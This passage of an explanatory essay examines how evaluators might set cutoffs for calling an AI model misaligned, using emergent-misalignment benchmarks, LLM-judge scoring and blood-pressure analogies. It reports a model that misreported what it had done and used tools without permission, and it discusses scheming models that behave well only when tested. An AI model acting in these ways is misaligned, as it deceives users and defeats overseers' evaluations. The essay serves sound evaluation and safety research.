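Qwen3-8B became much more sycophantic, while Gemma-3-4B's sycophancy hardly changed. Both Gemma models had a larger shift in deception than Qwen3-8B. The overall shift is not exactly the average of the column, because some behaviours are missing for some datasets.

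Domingues and colleagues then gave all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions that most emergent misalignment studies use, and found 1,317 pairs of models with the same misalignment rate. For each pair, they identified the behaviour on which the two models differed most. The median of these largest differences was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they measured the same model twice on different samples of items. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

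Deception was the behaviour that differed most in 63% of the pairs with such a gap, and discrimination in 21%. Part of deception's lead must come from the formula, which magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. But the usual questions also detect deception poorly. The rate on those questions accounts for 28% of the variance in deception, compared with 79% for anti-human sentiment.

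Many of the matched pairs probably had rates at or near zero. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions despite an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination, and models trained on wrong mathematics had the same average rate despite an average shift of 0.31 in deception. Using 56 questions instead of adding scales helped only a little, reducing the unexplained variance in the profiles from 40.5% to 35.8%. Five models with high rates, between 45% and 48%, had very similar profiles, possibly because badly misaligned models have less room to differ.

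### The case for a single severity score

The same benchmark provides the best evidence for a general severity score. The overall shift had a correlation of 0.84 with the rate on the eight questions and 0.90 with the rate on 56 questions. Pairs with identical rates had a median difference of 0.041 in overall shift, compared with 0.243 for pairs with different rates. The rate is therefore a fairly good measure of how much a model has changed, though it is a poor guide to what has changed.

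Domingues and colleagues also calculated how many independent dimensions the eight behaviours amount to, using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of behaviours that account for most of the variation. The result was 1.63, where 1 would mean that all eight were perfectly correlated and 8 would mean that they were unrelated and varied equally. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and models that scored higher on it tended to have larger shifts in all eight behaviours. The second component (9.8%) was mostly deception, and the third (4.1%) was mostly CBRN.

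This looks like the general factor that would justify a single severity score, but 1.63 probably exaggerates how well one score would work. Before calculating it, the researchers subtracted each dataset's average profile to isolate how the behaviours vary together within a dataset. This removed the average differences between datasets, such as those between insecure code and bad advice, which are a main reason to use a profile instead of a single score.

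The shared component may also measure how easily fine-tuning changes a model rather than how misaligned it is. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed in any behaviour, and Domingues and colleagues suggest this is because their training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. A model that resists training for such a reason will score low on all eight behaviours, which makes the behaviours look more closely related. *Beyond DSM Categories* similarly warns psychiatrists that finding the same statistical dimension repeatedly does not make it a dimension of disease, and asks for evidence about mechanism, prognosis and treatment as well. For misalignment, the equivalent would be evidence that the general score predicts harm in use, or which models a given remedy will fix.

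### Catalogues of AI disorders

Some writers have instead defined named disorders for AI systems. Nell Watson and Ali Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis*, published in 2025, lists 32 in seven groups, in a format modelled on psychiatric manuals. Medicine for AI's *Goal Alignment Disorders*, a chapter of an online catalogue, has four main entries with definitions, diagnostic criteria, symptoms and suggested treatments.

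The catalogue's central entry is Goal Misalignment Disorder. The diagnosis applies when a system clearly fails to meet human expectations despite scoring well on its internal reward, for example because it maximizes a proxy such as clicks. The catalogue suggests measuring the gap between internal scores and human satisfaction, but it doesn't specify how large the gap must be for a diagnosis, or list criteria with a minimum number that must be met. Evaluators therefore have even less guidance than the DSM gives psychiatrists.

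The entries also overlap. A system that keeps pursuing a misread goal after the user corrects it fits both Goal Misalignment Disorder and Instruction Comprehension Deficit Disorder. If the original request was ambiguous and the system never asked for clarification, Clarification Deficit Disorder may apply too. An evaluator could then report one failure as three disorders. Psychiatrists have a similar problem when a patient meets the criteria for several diagnoses, and one purpose of HiTOP is to record such overlap without multiplying diagnoses.

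A diagnostic name has an advantage over a profile because it can point to a cause and a remedy. The catalogue recommends clearer goal definitions for one disorder and training on dialogues with clarifying questions for another. But an evaluator would need evidence that models with the same diagnosis share a cause or respond to the same remedy, and the catalogue offers little. It describes one entry, Instrumental Convergence Syndrome (seeking power or survival as a means to other goals), as mainly a theoretical prediction.

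### What a profile costs the decision-maker

A developer has to choose whether to release, retrain or withdraw a model, and a profile of eight numbers does not determine that choice. The committee planning the next DSM defends diagnoses on similar grounds. Psychiatric Times quotes the committee as saying, "Clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options."

To compare two models, the developer has to decide how much each behaviour matters. With equal weights, Qwen3-8B is slightly worse than Gemma-3-12B in the table above. If deception counts for more than about 22% of the total, and the other seven behaviours share the rest equally, Gemma-3-12B is worse. A single misalignment rate also weights the behaviours, but the weights depend on which questions the researchers asked.

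The developer could instead set a separate cutoff for each behaviour and reject a model that exceeds any of them. If there were eight cutoffs, each wrongly rejecting 5% of acceptable models, and the errors were independent, the developer would reject 34% of acceptable models. The figure would be lower if the errors tended to occur in the same models, but the developer would still have to raise the cutoffs or accept more false alarms.

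Separate scores also need more data. With 400 independent answers, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Pooling 3,200 answers into one rate would reduce the standard error to about 0.5 points.

One compromise is to follow the ICD-11, where an evaluator rates overall severity first and then adds a few specific descriptions. For an AI model, the developer could set the main cutoff on a general score and add separate cutoffs for behaviours that the general score tracks poorly or that are too dangerous to average with the rest. Based on the EMERGE results, deception and CBRN are the obvious candidates for separate cutoffs.

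Unfortunately, LLM judges are least reliable on these two behaviours. Domingues and colleagues measured how well two LLM judges agreed with a human annotator using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Each judge averaged about 0.6 across behaviours, but they scored only 0.44 and 0.36 on deception, and both scored 0.30 on CBRN. These figures are imprecise because each behaviour had only about 22 test items. Still, a developer who gives either behaviour its own cutoff should have people check the answers that decide the result.

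## Choosing a cutoff and giving a reason for it

Since nobody has found a gap between aligned and misaligned models, anyone who calls a model misaligned has to choose a condition cutoff and defend it. Doctors have had to do the same for blood pressure, and they have changed the cutoff several times. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* (Flacco, Minoia and colleagues, 2026) traces these changes through 32 guidelines. The World Health Organization's first report, in 1978, put the start of hypertension at 160/95 mmHg. Its 1993 guideline, written with the International Society of Hypertension, lowered this to 140/90, and the American guideline of 2017 lowered it to 130/80. A person with a steady blood pressure of 145/85 would therefore not have had hypertension under the 1978 definition but would have had it under the 1993 one.

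A cutoff can be based on how unusual a reading is, where the risk starts to rise, or whether treatment helps. Each of these reasons has a counterpart for AI models, but the three reasons need different evidence and can lead to different cutoffs.

### Distance from normal

Medical laboratories often define an abnormal result by its rarity. They test healthy people, conventionally at least 120, and treat the middle 95% of results as the normal range. This means 2.5% of healthy people have results above the range, whatever the test measures.

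Reserving the diagnosis for unusual readings works badly for blood pressure, because the cutoff moves with the population. If everyone's pressure rose by 20 mmHg, the upper limit of normal would rise by the same amount, and the number of diagnoses would not change. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Jiao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied the fixed 130/80 cutoff to a 2011 survey of 12,499 adults in China and found that 58.0% had hypertension. A rule based on unusual readings could never diagnose a majority, even if most of the population were at risk.

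The obvious norm for a fine-tuned AI model is the same model before fine-tuning. The EMERGE benchmark uses this norm, expressing each behaviour as a shift from the original model. Doctors can similarly diagnose acute kidney injury by a rise in a patient's creatinine (a waste product in the blood) from that patient's earlier level.

A stricter comparison uses models fine-tuned on harmless data, because any fine-tuning can disturb a model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 5,000 exchanges about unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. They trained another copy on 200 ordinary, correct answers about scatological topics such as manure and medical stool samples. Each model then gave 150 answers to each of eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study. Of the 918 coherent answers from the unpopular-tastes model, 54 (5.88%)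 counted as misaligned. The model trained on scatological topics gave 47 misaligned answers out of 1,039 (4.52%). Gupta and colleagues cite a rate of 4.01% from another group's experiment with deliberately misaligned code.

A condition cutoff of 1% would therefore count two harmless fine-tunes as misaligned, and the 6% cutoff that Nghiem and colleagues used would only narrowly exclude them. Allowing for sampling error alone, the higher of the two fine-tunes' rates could be between about 4.4% and 7.4%. The real uncertainty is larger because all the answers came from the same eight questions.

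Two harmless models are also far too few to set a normal range. To copy the laboratories' method, researchers would have to fine-tune the same model on a hundred or more harmless datasets and find the rate that only 2.5% of the results exceed. They would also need to use the same judge throughout, since the rate for the unpopular-tastes model more than doubled when Gupta and colleagues changed the judge.

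A more basic objection is that AI models have no healthy population to serve as the norm. The original model, before fine-tuning, may itself behave badly. The original models in EMERGE were already often deceptive, so a fine-tuned model could match its original exactly and still mislead many people. Using the previous release as the norm has the same weakness. If each release were slightly worse than the last, no single comparison would look alarming.

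A baseline is still useful despite this objection. Comparison with harmless fine-tunes can show that insecure code made a model worse than ordinary training would have, which is what most studies of emergent misalignment are designed to test. But it can't show that the harmless fine-tunes are acceptable. Gupta and colleagues do not know whether their training weakened the model's safety training, damaged its general abilities or had some other effect. If it weakened the safety training, then 5.88% measures a real danger of ordinary fine-tuning, and treating it as normal would be like calling high blood pressure healthy because it is common.

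### Looking for a bend in the risk curve

A cutoff is easier to defend if harm stays flat up to some level of severity and then starts to climb. Blood pressure has no such point in the range where doctors diagnose hypertension. In 2002, the Prospective Studies Collaboration pooled 61 studies of about a million adults and found that the risk of dying from stroke or heart disease rose continuously from a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) of about 115 mmHg. Between the ages of 40 and 69, every additional 20 mmHg roughly doubled the risk, so it was about eight times as high at 175 as at 115.

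On an ordinary graph, a curve like this seems to turn upwards at some point, but where it seems to turn depends on the scale of the axes. On a logarithmic axis, the same figures form a straight line.

The blood pressure at which risk is lowest would be an impractical cutoff for diagnosis. In the Chinese survey, only about 32% of adults had a pressure below 120/80 without medication, so most adults would have a diagnosis if the cutoff were 115. The *World Heart Federation Roadmap for Hypertension* (2021) calls blood pressure "raised" when it is above the lowest-risk level of 110 to 115 mmHg, but defines hypertension as starting at 140/90.

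Nobody appears to have plotted an equivalent curve for AI models. To do so, researchers would need to score many models before release and then, for every million tasks, count confirmed harms such as deleted files, leaked data or injuries to users who followed bad advice. They would have to compare models with similar abilities and uses, because an agent with access to a company's servers can do more damage than a chatbot with the same misalignment rate.

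Serious incidents may be too rare for this to work well. Suppose a model causes one per million tasks and reviewers examine ten million tasks. They should expect ten incidents, but could easily find as few as 4 or as many as 17. A model that caused incidents twice as often would usually produce between 12 and 29, so reviewers might not be able to tell the two apart. Developers also try not to release their worst models, which would leave the upper end of the curve without data.

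Experiments could fill part of the gap. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence that a model behaves in a certain way from what they call functional evidence, which shows that the behaviour reliably causes a harmful effect in a realistic setting. Testing for effects on people usually requires human participants. Repeating such an experiment with models of different severity would give researchers several points on a risk curve without waiting for accidents.

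The curve relating misalignment to harm might have a bend, unlike the curve for blood pressure, because people can stop only a limited number of misaligned actions. Suppose a company's model takes 100,000 actions a day, a monitor flags every misaligned one, and the staff can stop up to 2,000 a day. At a misalignment rate of 2%, the staff can stop every misaligned action. At 3%, 1,000 get through each day. The company would have a good reason to put its cutoff at 2%, but that reason would no longer hold if it hired more staff or gave the model more work.

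### When acting does more good than harm

In 1971, the British physicians John Grimley Evans and Geoffrey Rose proposed defining hypertension as the level of blood pressure above which investigation and treatment do more good than harm. This definition does not require a bend in the risk curve. The cutoff depends on the available treatments as well as the disease, so a safer drug would lower it.

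American advice on medication has moved in that direction. According to Flacco and colleagues, the first official US guideline, in 1977, defined hypertension as a diastolic pressure of at least 90 mmHg but recommended drugs only at 105 or above. By the mid-1980s the threshold for drugs had fallen to 95, while the threshold for diagnosis was still 90.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave doctors a related rule in 1975, for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Let p be the probability that the patient has it, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

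p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging this gives the cutoff:

p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treating a sick patient is four times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 20%. If the benefit and harm are equal, the probability has to be above 50%.

A developer can use the same rule when a detector raises a flag. In the earlier example, where one checkpoint in a hundred was dangerous, a checkpoint flagged by Nghiem and colleagues' monitor had a 33% probability of being dangerous. A developer who considers releasing a dangerous model four times as bad as withholding a safe one should withhold the flagged checkpoint, even though two flags in three are false. A developer who considers the two mistakes equally bad should look for more evidence before deciding.

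The Pauker-Kassirer rule requires that someone has already defined the condition. For a graded condition, Evans and Rose's approach can be used to define it, by finding the severity at which acting starts to do more good than harm. Consider a hypothetical model whose misalignment rate the developer knows exactly. Withholding it deprives users of a useful product, a loss of 1 unit, and prevents 0.2 units of harm for every percentage point of the misalignment rate. At a rate of 3%, withholding prevents 0.6 units of harm, which is less than the loss. At 8%, it prevents 1.6 units, which is more. The cutoff is the rate at which the two are equal, 1 / 0.2, or 5%.

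If the model reaches ten times as many people and withholding it still loses 1 unit of benefit, each percentage point now causes 2 units of harm and the cutoff falls to 0.5%. But the lost benefit may also grow tenfold, in which case the cutoff stays at 5%. Wider reach lowers the cutoff only if the harm grows faster than the benefit, as it might if the new users were children or if the model also gained the ability to spend money and run software without asking.

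The cutoff also depends on what else the developer could do. Suppose extra monitoring costs 0.1 units and prevents half the harm. The table shows the net benefit of each action in the original example, compared with releasing the model as it is.

| Misalignment rate | Monitor | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.05 | −0.9 | Release as it is |
| 3% | 0.2 | −0.4 | Monitor |
| 6% | 0.5 | 0.2 | Monitor |
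| 12% | 1.1 | 1.4 | Withhold |

Monitoring the model is better than doing nothing when the rate is above 1%. Withholding it is better than doing nothing above 5%, but the rate must exceed 9% before withholding is better than monitoring. The option to monitor therefore raises the cutoff for withholding from 5% to 9%, even though the model is the same.

A very low cutoff also takes many answers to check. To be 95% confident that a model's rate is below 0.5%, a developer would need about 600 independent answers, none of them misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues scored at most 72 answers per checkpoint, so one misaligned answer would have put the measured rate at 1.4% or more.

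The obvious weakness of this method is that somebody has to put numbers on harm and benefit. Developers earn money from a release while other people may bear much of the harm, so they have a reason to overestimate the harm of withholding a model. Still, every cutoff implies a trade-off between harm and benefit, and outsiders can challenge an estimate more easily if the developer publishes it.

### Separating the diagnosis from the treatment

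When American cardiologists lowered the hypertension cutoff to 130/80 in 2017, they relied mainly on a trial called SPRINT. The trial had enrolled people at increased cardiovascular risk, who did better when their doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 instead of below 140. The new cutoff, however, applied to all adults. The table shows its effects in the United States, from an analysis by Paul Muntner and colleagues that Jiao and colleagues cite, and its likely effects in China.

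| | Hypertension, older guideline | Hypertension, 2017 guideline | Medication, older guideline | Medication, 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 31.9% | 45.6% | 34.3% | 36.2% |
| Chinese adults | 25.4% | 58.0% | 28.8% | 31.5% |
| Chinese adults aged 18 to 34 | 3.4% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The 2017 guideline expanded the diagnosis much more than the recommendation for medication. For people with blood pressure between 130/80 and 140/90, it recommended drugs mainly if they were over 65, had diabetes, kidney disease or cardiovascular disease, or had a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease of at least 10%. It advised the others to change their diet and habits. Under its definition, the proportion of Chinese adults under 35 with hypertension would be about nine times as high, but the proportion who should take drugs would stay the same.

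The older guidelines already used different cutoffs for diagnosis and medication. Some patients, including those with diabetes, qualified for drugs at a lower blood pressure than the one that defined hypertension, so the guidelines recommended medication for more adults than met their definition of hypertension.

Critics regard much of the new hypertension as overdiagnosis, meaning a diagnosis that will not benefit the patient. In 2003, an American guideline introduced the category "pre-hypertension" for pressures from 120/80 up to 140/90. A 2013 commentary, *Pre-hypertension*, asked in its subtitle whether this was another "pseudodisease". In 2017, the upper half of the range became hypertension. A diagnosis can also do harm without any drugs. In 1978, Brian Haynes and colleagues reported that Canadian steelworkers missed more work after learning that they had high blood pressure.

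The World Heart Federation had practical reasons for keeping the cutoff at 140/90. Treatment has a well-documented benefit at or above that level, most of the world uses 140/90, and health services in poorer countries could not manage the additional patients that a lower cutoff would bring. *Blood pressure and 10-year all-cause mortality*, a study in Peru, found that the 2017 cutoff doubled the prevalence of hypertension and recommended weighing the benefit to patients against the capacity of the health system.

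Defenders of the lower cutoff can reply that a diagnosis warns people while they still have time to change their habits, and that few of them would be put on drugs as a result, judging by the medication figures for 2017. This reply has become weaker since the 2025 guideline, which kept 130/80 as the definition but changed the rules for treatment.

*Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* (Sayed, Peterson and Navar, 2026) describes the new rules for prescribing blood pressure drugs. Doctors should prescribe them immediately to patients at or above 140/90, and to patients at or above 130/80 who have diabetes, kidney disease, cardiovascular disease or a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5%. Other patients at or above 130/80 first try three to six months of lifestyle change, and the guideline recommends drugs if their pressure doesn't fall below 130/80. So the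 risk estimate now affects when a patient starts medication more than whether they may eventually need it.

Sayed and colleagues applied both sets of rules to the 180 million US adults who were not taking blood pressure drugs. Under the 2017 rules, 18.7% qualified for the drugs. Under the 2025 rules, 18.4% qualify at once, and another 10.8%, or 19.4 million people, would qualify if lifestyle change failed. The adults who could become newly eligible are 45 years old on average and have a ten-year risk of 2.4%, which supports the critics. But their average 30-year risk is 14.4%, so defenders can argue that doctors who wait for the ten-year figure to rise will treat many of them too late.

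Lowering the cutoff from 10% to 7.5% did not increase immediate treatment, because the guideline also adopted a different risk calculator. Adults who qualified under both sets of rules had an average ten-year risk of 16.3% on the old calculator and 9.2% on the new one. A cutoff for misalignment would also need adjusting whenever evaluators changed the judge or the questions.

The Pauker-Kassirer rule gives a rough check on the 7.5% cutoff. By that rule, 7.5% is right if the benefit of treating a person who would otherwise develop cardiovascular disease is about 12 times the harm of treating anyone else. A doctor who thinks the ratio is closer to 30 should start treating at a risk of about 3%.

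AI evaluators could also separate diagnosis from treatment. Gupta and colleagues suggest that evidence of bad behaviour alone can justify monitoring a model or disclosing the behaviour in its documentation. Evidence that the behaviour causes harm makes a stronger case for restricting deployment. They add that the right threshold depends on how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative.

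Gupta and colleagues also consider the objection that catastrophic risks may require action before good evidence is available. People have used calls for more evidence to delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels, and the most unusual AI risks may be the hardest to measure. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions, but they don't accept researchers describing it as strong. They argue that repeated exaggeration would draw resources away from real problems and damage the credibility of safety research. On this view, a developer can reasonably hold back a model with a 2% misalignment rate without claiming that this rate makes it misaligned.

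### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI made a yes-or-no decision based on graded results. It scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave for the decision. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than the previous model in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

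OpenAI's explanation for the delay uses two of the grounds for a cutoff. The first is distance from normal, which OpenAI measured by comparing the model with the previous one. The second is a trade-off between harm and benefit. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes how the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behaviour. The comparison shows only that the new model is worse than the previous one. To conclude that it was too bad to release, OpenAI also had to judge that the likely harm outweighed the benefit of a more capable product.

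Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI regarded the levels of deception as high. But Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a near miss. The press accounts give no figure for the bar or for the model's results, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell, or whether the improvement in one behaviour could have made up for the decline in another. OpenAI needed a cutoff for release but didn't have to settle whether GPT-6.1 Astra was "misaligned", so a separate cutoff for that label would have added nothing.

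### If partial alignment is not enough

Anyone who weighs a little misalignment against a useful product assumes that a slightly misaligned model does only slight harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that alignment is not all-or-nothing, but that partial alignment would still probably end in catastrophe.

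Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone who understood the problem well could, in principle, build an AI with some tolerance for error. They object to inferring a mostly good outcome from mostly good behaviour. An AI might act nicely 95% of the time for reasons that would no longer apply once it had the power to do as it liked. They also doubt that developers could remove the remaining faults by trial and error, because the AIs weak enough to study safely will differ in many ways from the first ones powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible. They say this argument holds whether progress is fast or slow.

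If they are right, the risk curve for a superintelligence is nearly flat at the level of catastrophe and falls only very close to perfect alignment. Reducing the misalignment rate from 10% to 1% would then barely lower the risk. Under the Pauker-Kassirer rule, if releasing a misaligned superintelligence is a million times as bad as withholding an aligned one, a developer should withhold the system whenever the probability of misalignment is above about one in a million. If withholding were a hundred times as bad as that, perhaps because a less careful competitor would release one first, the cutoff would still be about one in 10,000. A misalignment rate measured on a few thousand test answers could not justify confidence that the probability is below even the higher cutoff.

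People who are less worried expect AI to improve gradually, so that developers can find and correct faults at each step. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, and measurements on current models cannot settle it. The argument is also weaker for models that people can still correct or shut down. A chatbot that gives harmful advice in 1% of its answers probably does less damage than one that gives it in 10%, and a graded cutoff makes sense for both.

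A developer could respond to both positions by lowering the cutoff as models become more capable, much as doctors start treating high blood pressure at a lower reading in patients with diabetes. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, then beyond some level of capability no score on a behavioural test should be enough for release, and the developer would need to understand why the model behaves well.

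### Models that behave well only when tested

All of these cutoffs depend on the measured severity being close to the true one. A few people have masked hypertension, with normal readings at the doctor's office and high ones at home. Some AI models might also seem less misaligned in tests than they are and, more troublingly, might do this on purpose. Gupta and colleagues define scheming as deliberately manipulating the training process, for example by performing well, in order to gain power or avoid modification. A scheming model could have a misalignment rate of zero on every test.

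Lowering the cutoff would not catch such a model, and would make a pass less reassuring. Suppose a developer believes a model has a 2% probability of being a schemer. If schemers always pass the test and other models pass 90% of the time, the probability after a pass is 2.2%. If a stricter cutoff lets only half of the other models pass, it is 3.9%. The stricter test removes more of the openly misaligned models, but a larger share of the models that remain are schemers.

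The Pauker-Kassirer rule can account for this because it uses the probability that a model is misaligned, which developers can estimate from evidence other than the score. If a developer considers releasing a schemer 99 times as bad as withholding a sound model, the cutoff is 1%. In this example, the probability is above 1% both before and after the model passes the test, so the developer should withhold the model until other evidence, such as an examination of its internal activity, brings the probability below the cutoff.

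Doctors find masked hypertension by having patients wear a monitor through an ordinary day. Developers can likewise watch how a model behaves in normal use, where it may have less reason to think it is being tested. But a scheming model could behave well for months while waiting for an opportunity worth taking, whereas a patient's blood pressure doesn't depend on the patient's plans.

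## Checking how far a misalignment rate depends on its cutoff

A condition cutoff such as 6% applies to a model's misalignment rate, which itself depends on the response cutoff, usually a score of 30. Anyone who compares a reported rate with a condition cutoff should know how much the rate would change under a slightly different scoring rule. Researchers who have kept the judge's scores can check this by recounting the responses with a new response cutoff, without running the model or the judge again. To test a different judge, they can run it on the saved responses. Since the responses stay the same, any change in the rate comes from the scoring.

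### A score of exactly 30

Researchers usually count a response as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30, but some also count a score of exactly 30. Gupta and colleagues tested how much this choice changes the misalignment rate. They used responses from a model that another group had fine-tuned on legal data, and from two harmless fine-tunes of their own, one on unpopular tastes and one on scatological topics. The last column of the table uses the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

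| Training data | Judge | Exactly 30 not counted | Exactly 30 counted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 26.87% | 42.00% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.72% | 9.62% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.02% | 12.87% | – |
| Scatological topics | GPT-4o mini | 3.15% | 6.78% | 4.52% |
| Scatological topics | GPT-5 mini | 5.18% | 7.18% | – |

About 15% of the legal model's responses scored exactly 30, so the boundary rule alone moved its rate by about 15 percentage points. The unpopular-tastes model has five different rates, from 3.7% to 12.9%. Under the 6% condition cutoff that Nghiem and colleagues used, the model would count as safe at two of those rates and dangerous at the other three.

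Comparisons between models are more stable than the rates themselves. When the same judge scores both models, the unpopular-tastes model has a higher rate than the scatological one in every column, though the gap ranges from 0.57 to 5.69 percentage points. A reader who took the rates from papers with different boundary rules could get the order backwards by comparing 3.72% for the unpopular-tastes model with 6.78% for the scatological one.

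Boundary rules differ, sometimes within a single paper. Schreiber and Goldstein use a judge that scores from 0 to 10. They count scores below 3 in one analysis and, to match an earlier study, scores of 3 or lower in another.

### Scores that cluster near the cutoff

The boundary rule matters so much because LLM judges tend to give round scores. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a judge scored 2,100 responses from misaligned models using only ten different scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the responses scored either 20 or 30. With a cutoff of "below 30", the misalignment rate is therefore close to the share of responses that scored 20. If a small change in the judge's instructions turned many 20s into 30s, the rate would fall sharply even though the responses were the same.

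Digit preference has the same effect on blood pressure readings. Suppose a nurse rounds every systolic reading to the nearest 10 mmHg, so readings from 135 to 144 are recorded as 140. If hypertension starts at 140, the nurse will diagnose people whose actual pressure is 135. If the rule were "above 140" instead, nobody below 145 would get the diagnosis. The wording of the rule moves the effective cutoff by 10 mmHg. A clinic can fix this with an automatic monitor that records every digit, but an LLM judge's score of 30 is not rounded from a more exact reading that someone could look up.

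Judges also differ in how often they use the ends of the scale. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the same 100 sentence completions to two judges. GPT-4.1-mini scored 81% of them at 0 or 10, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%. The two scores for a completion differed by 2.27 points on average, and their rank correlation was 0.60. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself much more closely than with GPT-4.1-mini, giving 94% of the completions the same score in all three repeated runs.

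If a judge gives few scores between 2 and 8, moving the cutoff within that range will hardly change the misalignment rate. But this stability may only show that the judge avoids the middle of the scale, and another judge might consider many of the same responses borderline.

### Averaging the judge's probabilities

The legal model's rate was 32.71% whether or not a score of exactly 30 counted, because a weighted average is almost never exactly 30. This result is therefore weak evidence that the rate is stable. If a judge gives similar weight to 20 and 40, the average will be near 30, and a slightly different cutoff could reclassify the response. Moving the cutoff to 25 and then to 35 would be more informative.

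Averaging is not possible with every judge. Gupta and colleagues could not use it with GPT-5 mini because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities. The method also usually reads only the judge's first token (a short piece of text that a model produces in one step), so it works only if the judge writes a number such as 85 as one token. The judge in the persona-subspace study writes one digit at a time, so the method would have read 85 as 8. Every coherence score would have been below 10, and the coherence floor would have rejected all the responses without an error message. A test before the main scoring revealed the problem, and the study used whole written scores instead. These avoided the error but clustered on round numbers.

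Researchers also have to decide what to do when the judge is unsure whether a response deserves a score at all. Domingues and colleagues let the judge either give a number or mark the response as a refusal. They discard the response if these options have a combined probability below 25%. Otherwise, they treat it as a refusal if that is more probable than all the numbers together, and average the numbers if it is not. For example, a judge might assign 35% to a score of 20, 25% to a score of 40 and 30% to a refusal. The numbers have a total of 60%, so the response gets a score:

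(0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 40) / 0.60 = 28.3

The response counts as misaligned, although the judge gave a refusal nearly the same probability as a score of 20.

### Moving the cutoff from 20 to 40

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied how consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts or across repeated samples, affects misaligned models. To check their results on emergent misalignment, they recounted about 509,000 scored responses using five response cutoffs. The table compares 75 training runs with the same models before consistency training.

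| Response cutoff | Runs in which the misalignment rate fell | Average reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | 1.6 |
| 25 | 97.3% | 4.3 |
| 30 | 97.3% | 4.3 |
| 35 | 96.0% | 6.7 |
| 40 | 96.0% | 6.7 |

The misalignment rate fell in at least 72 of the 75 runs at every cutoff tested, but the average reduction was about four times as large with a cutoff of 40 as with a cutoff of 20. A paper that reported only one cutoff would correctly show that the rate fell, but the size of the reduction it reported would be somewhat arbitrary.

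The repeated rows suggest that this judge, GPT-4o, also gave certain scores more often than others. Moving the cutoff from 25 to 30 changes nothing, so the judge probably gave few or no scores from 25 to 29. The same goes for 35 to 39. The five cutoffs Africa and Mani tested therefore amount to three different rules in practice.

About three quarters of the 6.7-point reduction came from responses that scored between 20 and 39. Africa and Mani infer that consistency training mainly removes borderline responses and has less effect on severe ones. That may be right, but checking it requires knowing how common each kind was before training. A 1.6-point reduction in severe responses, those scoring below 20, would eliminate four fifths of them if they had made up 2% of all responses, but only 16% of them if they had made up 10%.

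The check also covers only part of the evidence. In the main analysis, the misalignment rate fell in 115 of 160 runs (72%), much less consistently than in the 75 runs. If those 75 are among the 160, the rate fell in only about half of the others. A new cutoff is most likely to reverse the direction of the change in runs with small or mixed effects, so the other runs may not be as stable as the 75.

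In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of experiment. They fine-tuned four small models on advice that is good in one setting and bad in another. For example, a model that learns to recommend retaining research data may go on to recommend retaining private data from a mobile app. Their scale runs the other way, with 100 as the most misaligned score, and they count responses that score 70 or above as misaligned.

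One of the fine-tuned models was asked whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before storing background sounds. It recommended keeping the raw recordings, and the judge scored the answer 78. This answer counts as misaligned with a cutoff of 70 but not with one of 80.

Bakman and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 50 to 90. The absolute rates changed, but the overall pattern of higher rates after fine-tuning held for all four models and all three subjects they tested. Many of the effects were large. On questions about gender equality, for example, the rates at the standard cutoff rose from 0.6%–3.4% to 29.2%–51.1% after fine-tuning. An increase that large should remain under most changes to the scoring rule, so this check gives little reassurance about studies that report a difference of one or two points.

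### Other parts of the scoring rule

The coherence floor can change a result as much as the alignment cutoff. In the persona-subspace study, strengthening an internal pattern raised the misalignment rate to 45.4% of all responses. When the pattern was made one step stronger, only 4.7% of responses were coherent, and the rate dropped to about 5%. But 87.4% of the coherent responses were misaligned, so the drop did not mean the model had recovered.

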